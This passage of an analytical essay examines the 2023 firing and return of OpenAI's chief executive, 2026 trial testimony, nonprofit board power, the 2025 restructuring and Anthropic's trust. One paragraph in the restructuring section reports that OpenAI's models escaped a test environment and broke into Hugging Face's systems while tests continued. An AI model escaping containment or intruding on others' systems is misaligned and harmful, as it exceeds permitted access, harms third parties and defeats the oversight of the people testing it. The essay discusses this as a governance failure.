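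Altman often told the reporters that he did not remember events or remembered them differently. People on a call with him after the firing said that the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." He did not recall saying this, but he did not deny it.

Farrow and Marantz also reported that WilmerHale had produced no written report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Zvi concluded that the investigation was "mostly fake". His conclusion is hard to accept in full given the number of documents and interviews, but outsiders cannot check the investigation without a written report.

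### The testimony at trial

The jury in Musk's lawsuit heard from the main participants in May 2026. Murati's recorded testimony mattered most, because she had supplied Sutskever's evidence. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", undermined her, and set executives against one another. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify firing him, because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Her testimony supports the memo's description of Altman, but she disagreed with Sutskever's remedy.

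Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that she described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. In testimony covered by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The board was also hearing that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

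Asked under cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him a liar. He also rejected the idea that commerce and safety were opposed. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he argued only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

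Several witnesses had reasons to be partial, and Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies. Shivon Zilis, who testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling it, works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Sutskever also had financial reasons to favor OpenAI. He still owned a stake in it that had grown in value, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees, but he stood by the memo. This makes his account of his own distrust more credible, but it doesn't make him better informed about the events he knew of only through Murati.

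### False statements about safety reviews

Some of Altman's alleged falsehoods were about safety, so the competing explanations for his firing overlap. In the winter of 2022 he told the directors that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. The New Yorker reported that, as McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors and had not mentioned it.

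The most disputed case is GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the firing. OpenAI's deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed that review. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and that he now realised he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed it.

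Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Her testimony closely matches the episode in the memo, and it makes the accusation much stronger than it was when Sutskever passed it on, because she was describing her own conversation with Altman. It is still her word against Altman's general denial that he is dishonest, and it does not show that the model was dangerous.

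David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that it did not need one. He said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

Schizer's argument reconciles most of the evidence. Shear and WilmerHale could be right that the directors had no specific dispute with Altman over a product or the pace of development, and the directors could still have cared about his honesty because of safety. Sutskever drew the same connection in 2023, when he concluded that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

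## Whether a nonprofit board can govern a frontier lab

OpenAI's directors had the formal power to act on their distrust of Altman. A nonprofit has no shareholders who can vote its directors out, so whoever has a majority of the board, even for one meeting, controls the organisation. The directors used their majority to fire Altman on a Friday, but by the following Tuesday night they had agreed to give it up.

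### Why the board lost

The board controlled OpenAI's companies, contracts and job titles, but it could not make the people who built the models stay. A threat by hundreds of employees to resign is usually weak, because each of them has to find another job and the first to leave take the biggest risk. Microsoft made the threat believable by promising everyone a job. It also had the computers and the licences to OpenAI's existing technology, so the staff could expect to continue much of their work there. Nadella testified in 2026 that he made the offer to prevent OpenAI from imploding and to protect Microsoft's investment, according to California Insider.

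Employees also had money at stake. The planned share sale, at a valuation of $86 billion, would have let them cash out equity that would have been worth far less if the company had collapsed. Nobody can tell from their signatures on the letter how much the money mattered to them compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at the board.

The directors gave the staff no reason to side with them. Zvi Mowshowitz suggested at the time that they kept quiet because they had no single damning example. He argued that people who hear ten small complaints often judge the case by the weakest one. Giving details could also have created legal trouble and made a reconciliation harder. But the silence led Shear to threaten to quit, and Mowshowitz thought that threat did much to bring about the final compromise.

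Sutskever had not prepared for an employee revolt. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had expected employees to cheer. He denied this in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, but said he had not thought they would feel strongly either way.

By Monday the directors could realistically either hold out or take Altman back and at least bargain over their own replacements. If they held out, Altman and most of the staff could carry on at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them. Murati testified that she had feared OpenAI would fall apart, and Sutskever told the jury that he signed the employees' letter to try to save the company from destruction, according to Fortune. Even a director who was certain that Altman was dishonest had good reason to take him back, so he could return without answering any of the accusations.

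### A board with one move

Zvi attributed the board's defeat to a weakness that existed long before the firing. In his view, the board's only real powers were to hire and fire the chief executive and to choose new directors. Firing a chief executive is disruptive and damaging even when it works. A chief executive who knows this can make it more damaging, and Zvi believed Altman had done so by hiring people loyal to him and deepening OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. A board in this position will tend to tolerate each small offence, because none alone justifies the damage of a firing, and then act suddenly when the total becomes unbearable.

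One of Zvi's readers went further, arguing that if more than 90% of the staff will follow the chief executive out, and a rich partner will hire them, the organisation needs him more than he needs it. In that case, the reader argued, he has control unless the directors are willing to destroy the company.

Zvi's argument is too strong as a description of the law. Directors can also set policies, demand documents and create committees. In September 2024, OpenAI's new board defined the authority of a Safety and Security Committee that can hold back a model without anyone being fired. His argument works better as a warning that a board needs sanctions milder than firing in place before it falls out with the chief executive.

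### Regulation, better directors or investors

Jaan Tallinn concluded that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He had reason to favour such schemes, since he had put millions of dollars into AI startups and nonprofits linked to effective altruism. But "EA-motivated" was a loose description of OpenAI's governance, because the company's founders had designed its structure and effective altruists had only later gained seats on the board.

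Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson in The Economist in May 2024. They warned against leaving AI companies to govern themselves and called for regulation. According to The Decoder's summary, they also accused Altman of resisting the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied for the new board in the same magazine. They rejected the former directors' account and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) quoted the phrase. They also said WilmerHale's review had rejected the claim that any safety concern made it necessary to replace him. This went further than the finding they quoted, which was only that such concerns had not motivated the old board.

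There was little dispute about regulation. Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, reported that the new board agreed AI needs effective regulation and that OpenAI had just formed a safety committee led by directors. Taylor and Summers defended Altman's character but said little about whether a board can withstand commercial pressure. Their good experience with him is also limited evidence, because directors who depend on a chief executive for information cannot easily tell what he has left out.

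In a later TED talk covered by OODA Loop, Toner called for outside audits of leading AI companies and a system for reporting incidents, similar to the one used after plane crashes. Both would address the old board's dependence on what Altman told it. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* argues that four directors who barely explained themselves had no legitimate claim to decide on everyone's behalf. It expresses doubt that slow state regulation would be enough and supports more democratic control of companies.

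Sutskever's testimony supports a narrower conclusion, that the structure could have worked with better directors. He called the board inexperienced and the process rushed, and said that he had dealt with Toner and McCauley only infrequently in 2023 and that neither was often at OpenAI's offices. A board with closer ties to the staff might have foreseen the revolt or won some employees over. Zvi wrote that week that nobody would ever know whether an explanation would have won over enough employees to change the outcome. But better preparation would have meant consulting more people, and Sutskever believed Altman would have stopped the discussions if he had heard of them.

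Critics such as David Sacks, who wanted a board of founders and investors, thought the design was wrong. Directors with money at stake would have had a strong reason to consider employees, partners and the share sale before firing anyone. But they would also have had a reason to overlook a danger that fell mainly on outsiders, which OpenAI's founders had created the nonprofit to guard against. Nonprofit control of a business is also not unusual. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Daniel Hemel, a New York University law professor who testified for OpenAI, told the jury that most of the largest nonprofits have for-profit arms, and named Hershey and the maker of Firefox among companies that nonprofits control. Those companies are an imperfect comparison, because a workforce like Hershey's is unlikely to move to a competitor within days.

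### "Consistent with the mission"

Toner's remark about OpenAI's destruction shows how far apart these positions are. Sutskever testified under oath that the executives met the directors after the firing and told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission, and recalled that she put it "even more directly than that".

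He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but in this case his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

Toner's statement would be close to an admission of misconduct from a board that answers to investors, but it was correct in principle for OpenAI's board. That board's duty was to make AGI benefit humanity, and the company was a means to that end. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Zvi read Toner as making the narrower claim that a company under Altman's complete control, racing ahead without enough care, might be worse for the mission than no company.

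The directors' behaviour suggests that they did not want OpenAI to fail. The AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that they stepped aside when nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he took this as proof that they preferred to keep the company alive. Their retreat also shows why the principle that the board could let the company die gave them so little leverage. A threat to do so works only if the other side believes it, and at least one of the four directors who had fired Altman thought that letting the company die would betray the mission.

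The remark was a disastrous way to persuade frightened executives. The staff quoted it in their letter as evidence against the board, which had not explained Altman's conduct in a way that might have made the risk seem worth taking.

### The 2025 restructuring

When OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired her own financial adviser. According to Delaware News (2025), she aimed to keep the safety mission above investors' interests, keep the nonprofit in control and make sure it got a fair deal.

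The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms. The OpenAI Foundation holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the new company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the stated mission or sell the bulk of its assets. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

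When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, unlike in ordinary business, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the foundation's board and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

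The committee has used these powers. Kolter testified at the 2026 trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. Its requests for more data had also held up releases on other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, called this encouraging but noted that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the delays happened. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever stopped anything commercially important.

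Other critics doubt that the foundation really controls the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described the nonprofit as only "nominally" in control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) was more favourable, calling the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

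The critics' best evidence is that, apart from Kolter, the same people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. To remove the company's directors, the foundation's directors would mostly have to remove themselves. OpenAI agreed to have a second director who serves only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, but it had not named one by September 2026. By then it had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The coalition also found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company.

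A security failure tested the arrangement. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's power to halt a release is of little use if the danger arises during testing and its members do not hear of it, a problem the old board also had.

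State law might not fill this gap. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new safety framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the company's older voluntary framework. The older framework covers models used inside OpenAI, whereas the new one applies largely to released models. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. Outside regulation can therefore fail for some of the same reasons as a board if it does not cover the decisions that matter.

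### What the trial decided

At trial, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had neglected its duties. Schizer, their expert witness, testified that a charity's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. He said directors do not manage the charity themselves, but they must choose and evaluate its chief executive, and may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. On this view, the 2023 directors were entitled to dismiss Sam Altman.

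Schizer was more critical of the nonprofit's dealings with investors. He said the nonprofit gave up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment, and again in the 2025 restructuring, without adequately assessing what it received in return. All of this depended on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far.

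According to Piedmont Exedra's report of the cross-examination, Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson stressed that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board must do. Jackson then pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job.

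Jackson's question was effective on the financial claim but did not settle whether the nonprofit can steer the company. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified the same day that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience, and that in 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which worked on the risks of AGI. Kolter disputed the wider accusation that OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety. He testified that this was not his experience, and that about 200 people there worked on safety.

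On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk had argued that he could not have sued earlier because the wrong did not occur until Microsoft's investment in 2023. He said he would appeal, though the judge suggested that would be difficult (Fortune, 2026).

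The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, or on Schizer's view of the directors' duties to it. Even a ruling on those claims would not have settled whether the board was right to fire Altman, because the case was about what OpenAI owed Musk as a donor.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders founded, is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. To protect its mission, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described in September 2023, two months before Altman's firing. The trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. The trustees do not run the company or choose its chief executive, so their influence depends on the directors they pick.

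A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued in May 2024 that the trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had not published the size of that supermajority or the full trust agreement. The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger formal position on this point, since it decides for itself whether to give up its special shares.

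Both companies were preparing to go public in 2026, which would bring in many more investors with an interest in how these powers work. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation will keep its powers after a listing. Neither arrangement gives directors or trustees any hold over employees. If Anthropic's staff and its largest investors backed a chief executive whom the trust's directors wanted to remove, those directors could face the same choice OpenAI's board faced in 2023.
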